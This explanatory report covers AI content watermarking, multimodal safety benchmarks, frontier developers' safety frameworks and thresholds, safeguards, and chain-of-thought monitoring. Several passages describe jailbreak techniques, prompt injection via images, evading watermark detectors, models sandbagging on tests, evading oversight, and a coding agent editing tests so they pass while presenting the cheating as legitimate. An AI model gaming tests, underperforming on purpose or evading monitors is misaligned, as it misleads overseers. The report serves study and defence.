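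The provider total is higher than the number of generative AI makers that have signed, because companies that sell only marking or detection tools can also join. A company's absence is also weak evidence that it doesn't mark content, since non-signatories still have the legal duty and must show regulators that their own methods are adequate. Apple, for example, is one of Google's SynthID partners.

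### Should marks be compulsory?

The case for a mandate is that a chain of voluntary steps fails if one company opts out. A Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database calls the Content Credentials system "effectively useless" if social networks don't implement it. China already enforces labelling. Its internet regulator warned three ByteDance AI services about missing labels in April 2026, according to Billo. Indicator's *AI labels* reports that Britain's government was considering a mandate in March.

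Google signed the EU code but objects to some of the thinking behind it. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, argues that more regulation is premature while the technology is changing, and that overlapping labels could confuse people. IPTC lends the first objection some support. It says no current technique is at once effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, though the law requires these qualities only as far as is technically feasible. The second objection applies to visible labels but hardly to hidden marks, which take up no space on a page.

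A harder problem for both sides is that if most generated images carry a label, a fake without one may look more trustworthy than it does today.

### Who should be able to check?

According to *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), OpenAI's public checker recognises only OpenAI's content, and Meta's research demo recognises only images from Meta AI. A fact-checker who doesn't know which model made the bridge picture has to try one company's detector after another. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled five of the six.

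Signatories of the EU code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can use a common standard for sending queries to the right detector, or put a public signpost in the content showing which one to use. Either would save fact-checkers a lot of work but wouldn't make a weak detector harder to fool.

If anyone can use a watermark detector, a forger can keep editing a picture and testing it until the watermark disappears. Closing the detectors would keep out journalists as well as forgers. Limits on use are a reasonable compromise, since someone checking ten pictures a day would barely notice a cap that stops a program from testing thousands of small edits. OpenAI limits the rate of requests to its verification service and lets organisations apply for a higher allowance.

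### Models that run on the user's own computer

ChatGPT's users can't skip the step that adds a watermark, because it happens on OpenAI's servers. With an open-weight image generator, a user can run the model on their own computer and delete the code that adds the watermark. A developer can make this harder by training the model to produce watermarked images directly, though a skilled user may be able to train the watermark out. The EU code recommends building the watermark into the model but doesn't require it, according to the law firm PLMJ.

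Whether the rules are worthwhile for open-weight models depends on what the rules are meant to do. Most people will never modify the watermarking software, so default marks can prevent a lot of innocent confusion, such as when a picture loses its caption as people share it. They offer little protection against a determined forger, who can choose a generator without marks. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both release open-weight models, have signed the provider section of the code of practice.

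### Testing text and images together

The plane question comes from *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), a test that the benchmark consortium MLCommons funded. *MSTS* pairs each of 200 sentence fragments with a photograph and phrases it both as a question ("Should I…?") and as a plan ("I am going to…"), which makes 400 prompts. The danger in each prompt is fully clear only when a model combines the text with the image. People judged the answers of ten models from 2024.

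The three commercial models gave unsafe answers to at most 1% of the prompts, while the seven open-weight models did so for 2.5% to 14%. Some of the safe answers were accidental. The worst performer, Salesforce's xGen-MM, gave harmless answers in another 54% of cases without recognising the danger, often because it asked for clarification or misunderstood the picture. A more capable version might understand the question and give a dangerous answer.

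To isolate the effect of the images, the researchers rewrote every prompt as text alone, so that "Should I cut this?" with a photo of an arm became "Should I cut my arm?". MiniCPM-2.6, an open-weight model, gave 29 unsafe answers out of 400 with images and 10 with text alone. GPT-4o gave four in both cases. Images can therefore weaken a model's safeguards, but they don't always, and a test of two older models can't show how common the problem is.

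MLCommons then tested resistance to deliberate attacks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) tested open-weight models on hazardous prompts, then on the same prompts rewritten with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The "resilience gap" is the drop in the share of safe answers from the first test to the second.

| | Text only | Text and image |
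|---|---|---|
| Models | 39 | 5 |
| Original prompts | 1,200 | 400 |
| Types of hazard | 12 | 5 |
| Safe answers before the attack | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Safe answers under attack | 60.1% | 58.0% |
| Resilience gap | 19.8 points | 25.3 points |

The two tests used different models, prompts and attacks, so the larger gap for images does not prove that images make models easier to attack. The image test also included only two attack methods, one of which always worked on one model and never worked on another.

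The AI judge that marked the answers also made different numbers of mistakes. In the text test, it passed 17.1% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe answers as harmful. In the image test, the rates were 5.5% and 9.0%. Such mistakes make a gap look smaller than it is. If the same error rates applied before and during an attack, a true gap of 30 points in each test would appear as:

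text only: 30 × (1 − 0.171 − 0.297) ≈ 16 points

text and image: 30 × (1 − 0.055 − 0.090) ≈ 26 points

The judge's errors alone could therefore produce a larger difference than the one MLCommons found. This calculation is rough because MLCommons measured the image judge's errors on prompts without attacks. The results are good evidence that jailbreaks work on both kinds of model, but not that images make jailbreaks more effective.

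*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, gives stronger evidence of a weakness with images. It asked 17 models, including GPT-5, to classify 8,187 pairs of images and text as safe, borderline or unsafe. Accuracy was about 90% when the image and the text were each plainly unsafe, but fell to between 20% and 55% when both were harmless alone and dangerous only together. In 34% of the errors in judging the combined meaning, the model had classified the image and the text correctly on their own.

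Making models more cautious only partly solves the problem. Palaskar and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5, when given one set of instructions, refused 62.4% of borderline requests, many of which deserved help. Different instructions cut that to 10.4%, but also cut refusals of unsafe requests from 90.8% to 53.9%.

MLCommons is developing more than 7,000 text-and-image prompts in languages that include Hindi, Tamil and Korean, according to MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate*. Native speakers check the prompts for local relevance. Testing in several languages matters because MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 36.5% of the Hindi questions in the earlier test, against 3% in English. Staff from Microsoft and Google DeepMind lead the work. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI among the other collaborators in its risk group. The jailbreak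 benchmark is still a draft, although MLCommons had planned a full version for early 2026.

### Instructions hidden in images

An agent that works from screenshots can encounter hostile instructions in images as well as in text. For example, an agent shopping for office chairs might open a product photo with a command written across it. A filter that checks only the page's text would miss the command. Goel and colleagues mention images as one route for prompt injection, but their benchmark covers only attacks by the user, so its scores don't show how easily a third party's image could hijack an agent.

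Software could extract the words from each image and pass them to the usual filters, but it may miss text that the model can read. As with hostile text, a fixed limit, such as a cap on the agent's spending, is more dependable than filtering.

### Sexual images of children and images made without consent

Marking does little for the victims of sexual deepfakes, since a label doesn't undo the humiliation. Joint commitments on such images therefore concentrate on stopping models from producing them. In April 2024 ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI, adopted principles from the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. They promised to remove sexual images of children from training data, test whether their models can produce such material, and remove from their platforms services that "nudify" pictures of children.

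That September the White House announced voluntary commitments that also cover adults. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their models against image-based sexual abuse. They also agreed to remove nude images from training data where appropriate, which leaves a lot to each company's judgement.

Outsiders can't easily check whether companies have kept these promises. In many countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children, even to test a model. Röttger and colleagues left child sexual exploitation out of their image test because of the legal and ethical risks. MLCommons' text benchmark includes it, and the share of safe answers in that category fell from 77.3% to 59.2% under attack. But the models in both tests reply in text, so neither test measures what an image generator will draw.

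Journalists can check what companies allow on their platforms. Indicator reported in March 2026 that Meta was still making money from AI "nudifiers", apps that undress people in photographs. This doesn't prove that Meta broke its 2024 promise, which concerns pictures of children, but such apps can endanger children even if their advertising never mentions them.

### World models

Industry groups have written much less about multimodal models as a category, and almost nothing about world models. The reports from the World Economic Forum's working group focus on agents. As of September 2026, no title on the Frontier Model Forum's publication list was devoted to multimodal or world models, though titles are a crude measure, since a paper on biological risk may well apply to a model that reads laboratory photographs. MLCommons has done more on multimodal safety, but its shared tests use still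 images, not sound or video.

World models need different tests from the ones described here. Suppose a delivery robot uses one to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. A wrong prediction could injure someone even if the model has produced no forbidden content and nobody has mistaken its output for a recording. Testers would have to compare the model's predictions with what pedestrians do to find that kind of fault.

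## When a model counts as dangerous: thresholds and tests

Frontier developers have worked together much more on testing for rare, very large harms, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, than for more common, smaller ones, such as a delivery robot injuring a pedestrian. They can't test for an epidemic directly, so they test whether a model has the abilities that would help someone cause one. Each company's safety framework sets the rules for these tests and for how the company responds to the results.

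### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks follow the same steps. For chemical weapons, they might look like this:

1. The company names a risk, such as someone using the model to make a nerve agent.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which it demands stronger safeguards. Here, the threshold might be that the model significantly helps a person with a basic science education make such a weapon.
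3. It tests the model before release, and again after major improvements.
4. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards and checks that they work. If they don't work well enough, it withholds the model or stops developing it.

A threshold is a stand-in for risk, because nobody can reliably estimate how likely an attack is or how many people it would harm. Computing power is easy to measure, but a model trained with more of it isn't necessarily more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), describes capability thresholds as a compromise between estimating risk directly and measuring computing power, and as the kind of threshold companies use most for biological risk.

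### From Seoul to the law

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments, which have grown from sixteen signatories to twenty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The latest edition, from December 2025, lists twelve frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none on the list.

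All twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven address how to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. A test that fails to do this can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic and Google have replaced the framework versions that METR compared.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds. The passage METR quotes doesn't set the thresholds, so each company still chooses its own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Its signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists New York's RAISE Act as another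 law that built on company frameworks.

Companies partly separate their legal duties from their voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while its older Preparedness Framework goes further in places. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal compliance and describes its main policy as voluntary. A company might therefore break a promise made only in its voluntary policy without breaking the law.

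### What the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed

In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its six members had similar biological thresholds, with slight variations. Under each, a model needs further scrutiny or safeguards if it is capable of "significantly enabling", compared with other available resources, people with "limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". Members fully agreed only on measuring this kind of uplift, though several also had thresholds for help to experts.

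The members' wording still allows them to reach different decisions about the same model. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1% to 10%. That might count as significant assistance, which was Anthropic's test at the time. It would probably not meet Amazon's threshold, which required that the model enable a non-expert to "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" and suggests that members might try to agree on a definition.

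The same level name can mean different things at different companies. Microsoft rated a model "critical" if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and use a known weapon. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it helps a novice make a known weapon, and reserves "Critical" for novel threats or a model that can do all the work itself.

In the February 2026 report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum looked beyond non-expert uplift and found broad agreement that a model needs extra safeguards if it can carry out an entire cyberattack without human help. Such a model could attack thousands of targets without rest, far more than the few a human hacker can attend to at once. Nearly every member also treated the discovery of "zero-days", flaws that a software's maker doesn't yet know about, as a major warning sign.

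The members' frameworks generally do not discuss how highly skilled, well-funded hackers might use a model. Such hackers may gain less from a model than novices would, but they can do the most damage.

### The thresholds now in force

The table simplifies the current thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three companies' biological thresholds also cover chemical weapons, and Google's cover radiological and nuclear weapons as well.

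| Risk | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use potentially catastrophic weapons | High: meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat | Tracked: helps people with low to medium resources enough to risk significant but not severe harm |
| Biological, higher level | Replaces the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process itself | Critical: helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
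| Cyber | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this against many well-protected systems without a person's help | Critical: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | High: equals giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Acceleration: has substantially sped up AI progress. Automation: could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

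Anthropic's cell is empty because its current policy has no cyber threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report listed one for every member as of January 2026, and Anthropic's covered sophisticated destructive attacks. Anthropic rewrote its policy eleven days after the report came out. Anthropic may still test for hacking and restrict it under other policies, but the six members' frameworks no longer all include a cyber threshold.

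OpenAI's column may also change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework in August, after one unreleased model breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and another appeared to be nearing the highest cyber level.

### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a company trains a model that makes it much easier for a biology student to produce a known biological weapon. The model gives experts no useful help, can't design anything new, and is unremarkable at hacking and AI research.

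Under OpenAI's framework, this model counts as High. OpenAI could continue training it if it had suitable security against theft, but couldn't release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the model were Critical, OpenAI would need safeguards during development, even without plans to release it.

Under Anthropic's policy, the model crosses the lower biological threshold if the weapon could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic plans to protect such models at least as well as it does now, with filters on users' requests and the model's answers, exemptions for trusted users, and continual attempts to defeat its own safeguards. It also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it.

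Google would need to know how much harm the weapon could do. If the expected harm is severe, the model reaches a critical level, and Google must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the expected harm is significant but not severe, Google still assesses the remaining risk but doesn't need a safety case.

The frameworks differ more if the safeguards prove weak. OpenAI and Google would normally have to withhold the model from the public, though both make allowances for what rivals have released. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether to proceed, and the company has to explain in a published risk report why the benefits justify the risks.

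A model that reaches the highest level can still be released. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to reach the Critical cyber level. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for Astra's release. The Preparedness Framework has no cyber level above Critical, so OpenAI would have to define one to satisfy the European code's requirement for a tier that the model hasn't reached.

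A release can also be partial. Google's framework treats small, private releases as less risky than public ones. According to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google initially withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public in September.

### What the tests can show

The table describes the main ways to test for dangerous cyber abilities. All but the capture-the-flag and cyber-range exercises have close equivalents in biology.

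| Method | What testers do | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Give the model fixed questions or tasks | The model may have seen the answers in training, or the test may be too easy to separate strong models |
| Capture the flag | Ask an agent to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text | The agent has a clearer goal than a real attacker, and solutions may be online |
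| Cyber range | Let an agent attack a simulated company network | Nobody may be defending the network |
| Red-teaming | Have specialists probe the model for dangerous help | The result depends on the specialists' skill and imagination |
| Uplift study | Compare people who use the model with people who don't | A small study can miss a real effect |

The tools that testers provide can also change the result. An agent with professional hacking software will get further than the same model in a chat window. Developers don't all provide the same tools, so two companies' scores may not be comparable even on the same test. They often use different tests, too. The Frontier Model Forum gives a partial list of nine public cyber benchmarks that its members cite, and only two of the nine are cited by more than one member.

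To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, the Frontier Model Forum recommends weighing several kinds of evidence together instead of relying on a single score, but it says it is still unclear which combination is enough. For biological threats, it suggests concentrating on bottlenecks, the steps where would-be attackers usually fail. A model that explains easier steps very well may add little danger if it can't help with these.

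AI research is difficult to test for another reason. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It has since changed the definition twice. The current policy uses an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year. Together that makes a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

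(3 × 3)² = 9² = 81

So the threshold would require an 81-fold improvement in a year, and it would have to be plausible that automated research was largely responsible. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI researchers, but their work keeps it at ninefold. They have doubled the rate of progress, since two years at threefold also give a ninefold improvement, but the threshold isn't met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic designed the threshold this way because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

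### A trial with 153 novices

Benchmarks show that models know a lot of biology, but a novice also has to handle cells and equipment. Hong and colleagues tested whether models help with this practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with ordinary internet resources alone. The participants then attempted tasks in a real laboratory that resemble parts of producing a virus.

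About four people (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks with AI and about five (6.6%) without it, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

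The completion rates are too low to rule out a substantial effect. Suppose AI really doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. With about 76 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 / 76) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

The gap must be about 9.4 points to be statistically significant, but the true gap would be only 6.6, so a trial of this size would detect the doubling roughly one time in four.

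The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't establish the same for models released more than a year later, which may give better advice to people who have had more practice using them. Waiting for this kind of evidence would also delay a developer's release by months, since the laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025 and the results came out the following February.

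### Whether tests would catch a sudden jump

Anthropic already treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached the lower of its two biological thresholds. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

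This doubt is reasonable. Google, for example, sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This works if abilities grow steadily. If one training run takes a model from well below the alert threshold to above the critical level, Google will find out only when it tests the finished model, after training it without the additional protections. Google can test more often when progress speeds up, but only after it notices the change.

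Anthropic's first policy called for tests to leave a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. A model would pass only if one trained with six times the effective compute would probably still be below the threshold. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024 because its tests couldn't support such precise predictions.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. The biological assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility.

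### Compared with what?

Every threshold for "uplift" needs a baseline, because uplift is how much easier a model makes a task than it would otherwise be. OpenAI compares a novice who uses the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons seems to be a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In May 2025, Amazon and Meta were using publicly available tools and research, a baseline that improves over time.

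The choice of baseline can decide whether a model counts as dangerous. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous procedure with 2021 tools, and each of five successive models raises that chance by one percentage point. Compared with 2021 tools, the fifth model raises the chance from 2% to 7%. Compared with the latest public model before it, each model adds only one point, so five companies could each conclude that their own model was harmless even though the chance had more than tripled.

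If the baseline is fixed at 2021, however, a model that only repeats websites and textbooks will look more dangerous as those sources improve, even if it gives an attacker nothing new. The Frontier Model Forum sees merit in both approaches and does not choose between them.

A fixed baseline would make sense for deciding when a model needs scrutiny, and a current one for estimating what a particular release would change. Google does roughly this. Under this approach, however, the comparison with the current baseline strongly influences whether the model is released.

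### When a rival releases first

In April 2025 OpenAI said it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, as reported in *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google's framework also lets the company consider whether a rival's model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards.

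Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity, defends the change. It points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

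Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good. "Highly capable" here means that the model meets the AI research threshold, so neither promise applies to a model that only helps people make weapons. In other cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause but doesn't commit to one.

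The argument from rivals is sound in the narrow case where anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain weapon, since a second model with the same knowledge adds little risk. But two models rarely have exactly the same abilities, and a rival may fix its safeguards a month later. A company that had relaxed its rules would then have the weakest protection on the market, and others could cite it as a reason to relax theirs. An adjustment would be easier to defend if it expired when the rival's safeguards improved.

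Companies also judge their rivals' safeguards themselves, often with little inside information. As an extra check, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report if the comparison with other developers plays a major part in a decision to proceed.

### Persuasion and loss of control

OpenAI's first framework had a category for persuasion. A model reached the top level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in 2025 because persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI still bears responsibility, even though many of the problems with persuasion need a response from society.

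Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. The threshold covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In METR's comparison, Nvidia was the only other company that covered persuasion or manipulation.

Harmful persuasion is hard to test for. Researchers can measure in an afternoon whether a chatbot changes someone's opinion, but the feared harm might come from small effects on millions of people over several months. Developers therefore have good reason to be modest about any threshold they set, but the difficulty of testing is a weak reason to set none. OpenAI's original top level for persuasion described a model dangerous enough to deserve attention even if the test for it was poor.

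Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it. Anthropic and Google both now have thresholds for this risk, but they define them differently. Anthropic's depends partly on how people use a model. It applies to systems that organisations rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently and covertly well enough to make serious sabotage plausible. The same model could therefore cross the threshold at an AI company that lets it help train its successor, but not at a small business that uses it to answer emails.

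Google asks whether a model can understand its own situation and get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model undermining human control. This test doesn't require evidence that the model is inclined to do so. Google considers the model's tendencies afterward, when it assesses how much risk remains.

OpenAI's three main categories are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Loss of control isn't one of them, but the company has begun to address it in other documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some risks from models that evade oversight, including inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Developers would then check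 for danger before the model is finished, which is important because loss of control can occur without any public release.

### Who can change a threshold

Companies can change their own thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google reviews its framework at least once a year and refers changes to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not name.

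These changes are frequent. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. As of 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current. Google DeepMind lists four versions of Google's framework since May 2024. OpenAI's 2025 update ended a rule that, according to Fortune (2025), had barred the release of any model above "medium risk".

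Frequent revision can be reasonable, because early thresholds were often vague and companies have learned from testing. But a company also has an incentive to redefine a threshold that its next model is about to cross. Outsiders can look for this by comparing versions, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing most of its changes.

Such changes can be hard to judge, as with Anthropic's higher biological threshold. In 2025 it covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for instance by speeding up its existing work. Since May 2026 it has covered models that could stand in for a rare specialist in developing a novel weapon. A model that only sped up a state programme might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, but the new wording also covers private groups with a few million dollars. Anthropic said the revision would better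 track the threat it is concerned about. Six months later, it used the new wording to judge Mythos 5.2.

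## Safeguards, monitoring of model reasoning, and open weights

A model that reaches a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards. Suppose a chatbot could help a student make a known biological weapon. If it runs on its developer's servers, the developer can train it to refuse, filter its conversations, limit who can use it and watch for suspicious accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes how the Forum's members use or study these methods, and what the methods' weaknesses are. Members typically combine several methods, because an attacker may find a way around any one.

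### Training a model to refuse

A model's initial training gives it broad knowledge but doesn't teach it to withhold any. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, including refusals. They also use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer, or that a second AI system rates as following written principles.

This training stops a student who directly asks for instructions. But the dangerous knowledge is still in the model, and the student may be able to draw it out with a jailbreak, such as rewording the request, splitting it into small steps or putting it in a different context. If the developer responds by making the model more cautious, it may start refusing ordinary medical questions.

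Developers and outside specialists test refusals by trying to jailbreak the models. The security startup Gray Swan publishes results of its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For biological weapons, the rate was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Gray Swan also runs public contests. In one that ended in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of them succeeded even once, so the successful contestants averaged:

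157,308 ÷ 1,179 ≈ 133 breaks each

Most contestants failed to get past the safeguards, but a minority succeeded repeatedly. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer worried about novices, as long as the skilled minority don't publish their methods.

### Filtering inputs and outputs

Filters can catch some of what refusal training misses. The cheapest kind is a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects patterns in a model's internal activations. A probe can sometimes detect a problem even when the text looks harmless, but engineers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model. A second language model that checks whether conversations are harmful is easy to set up, but slow and expensive at scale. A classifier trained specifically for the job usually costs more than a probe but less than a second language model.

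Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are of this last kind. Anthropic wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, used them to generate training examples, and trained the classifiers on those examples. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people looking for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden questions.

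Developers judge a filter by its recall, the share of harmful conversations it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are harmful. It is hard to score well on both when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon, and a filter catches 95% of these but also flags 0.1% of innocent conversations. Out of ten million conversations, it would flag:

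harmful: 100 × 0.95 = 95

innocent: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

The recall is 95%, but the precision is below 1%. If the filter blocks everything it flags, about 10,000 people with legitimate questions get no answer. If employees review the flagged conversations first, they have to read thousands of private exchanges to find 95 harmful ones. Developers can reduce the burden by running a filter that uses little compute on everything and a more thorough one on what the first flags.

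Filters that check one message at a time can also miss a request that an attacker has split into innocent-looking questions, especially if the attacker asks them from different accounts.

### Limiting access and monitoring use

Some people have good reasons to ask dangerous questions, such as a vaccine researcher who may need to discuss what makes a virus spread. A developer can verify the researcher's identity and offer a version of the model with fewer restrictions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a trusted access scheme of this kind called the Fairwind Program. Such schemes keep anonymous users away from the less restricted version, but they fail if someone steals a researcher's password or if the researcher is the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers monitor approved users for misuse and require them to follow good security practices.

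Developers can also release a model in stages, so that problems appear while few people have access. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". Kavukcuoglu then announced that Google had opened it to consumers as well as businesses on 13 October. Thirteen days may be enough to find an obvious jailbreak, but probably not to notice someone assembling instructions over several months.

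Monitoring after release is better suited to catching patient attackers. Logs can show that one account has asked a series of related questions, or that a researcher's account is suddenly active in another country, and the developer can then suspend the account. But detailed logs also contain a lot of private information about innocent users, and an attacker with many accounts is still hard to spot.

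A company can test its monitoring by having one team try to misuse the model while another tries to catch them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards separately and together, and says many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have. Companies also pay outsiders who report new jailbreaks. But the Forum's report gives hardly any figures on how well members' safeguards work in daily use.

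### Protecting the weights

All these protections depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights (its trained parameters). A thief who copied them could run the model without filters, accounts or logs, and could train it to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI's framework therefore requires security against theft while a model at the framework's High level is still in development.

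*Frontier Mitigations* excludes organisational security, which the Frontier Model Forum covered in a separate brief in 2024. A company can test its defences by paying specialists to attempt a break-in, but their failure doesn't show that other attackers would fail too. A real break-in is unusually serious because a company can't recall a stolen file the way it can suspend an account.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on this practice, called "adversarial distillation", in February 2026.

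### Why developers want to read a model's reasoning

An agent can misbehave even when its user has asked for something reasonable. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a program so that it passes its tests could change the tests instead. A programmer who looked only at the results would see that every test had passed.

The agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, might reveal a plan to edit the tests because that would be quicker than fixing a difficult bug. A second model that reads the reasoning could then block the edit.

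A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so to solve a long problem it has to write down intermediate steps and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division. Delaney, Guest and Araujo make a similar comparison with human thinking in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A harmful plan that needs many steps should therefore leave some trace in the model's written reasoning. Harm that needs little reasoning, such as repeating a dangerous fact, may leave none, and the written steps don't always match what the model computes internally.

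OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far better with access to a model's reasoning than with only its actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks that gave agents chances to cheat. In 72% of cheating episodes, the agent explicitly stated its rationale in its reasoning. Models often presented the cheating as legitimate problem-solving, so monitors can't look only for open admissions.

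### What the laboratories' researchers and the Forum recommend

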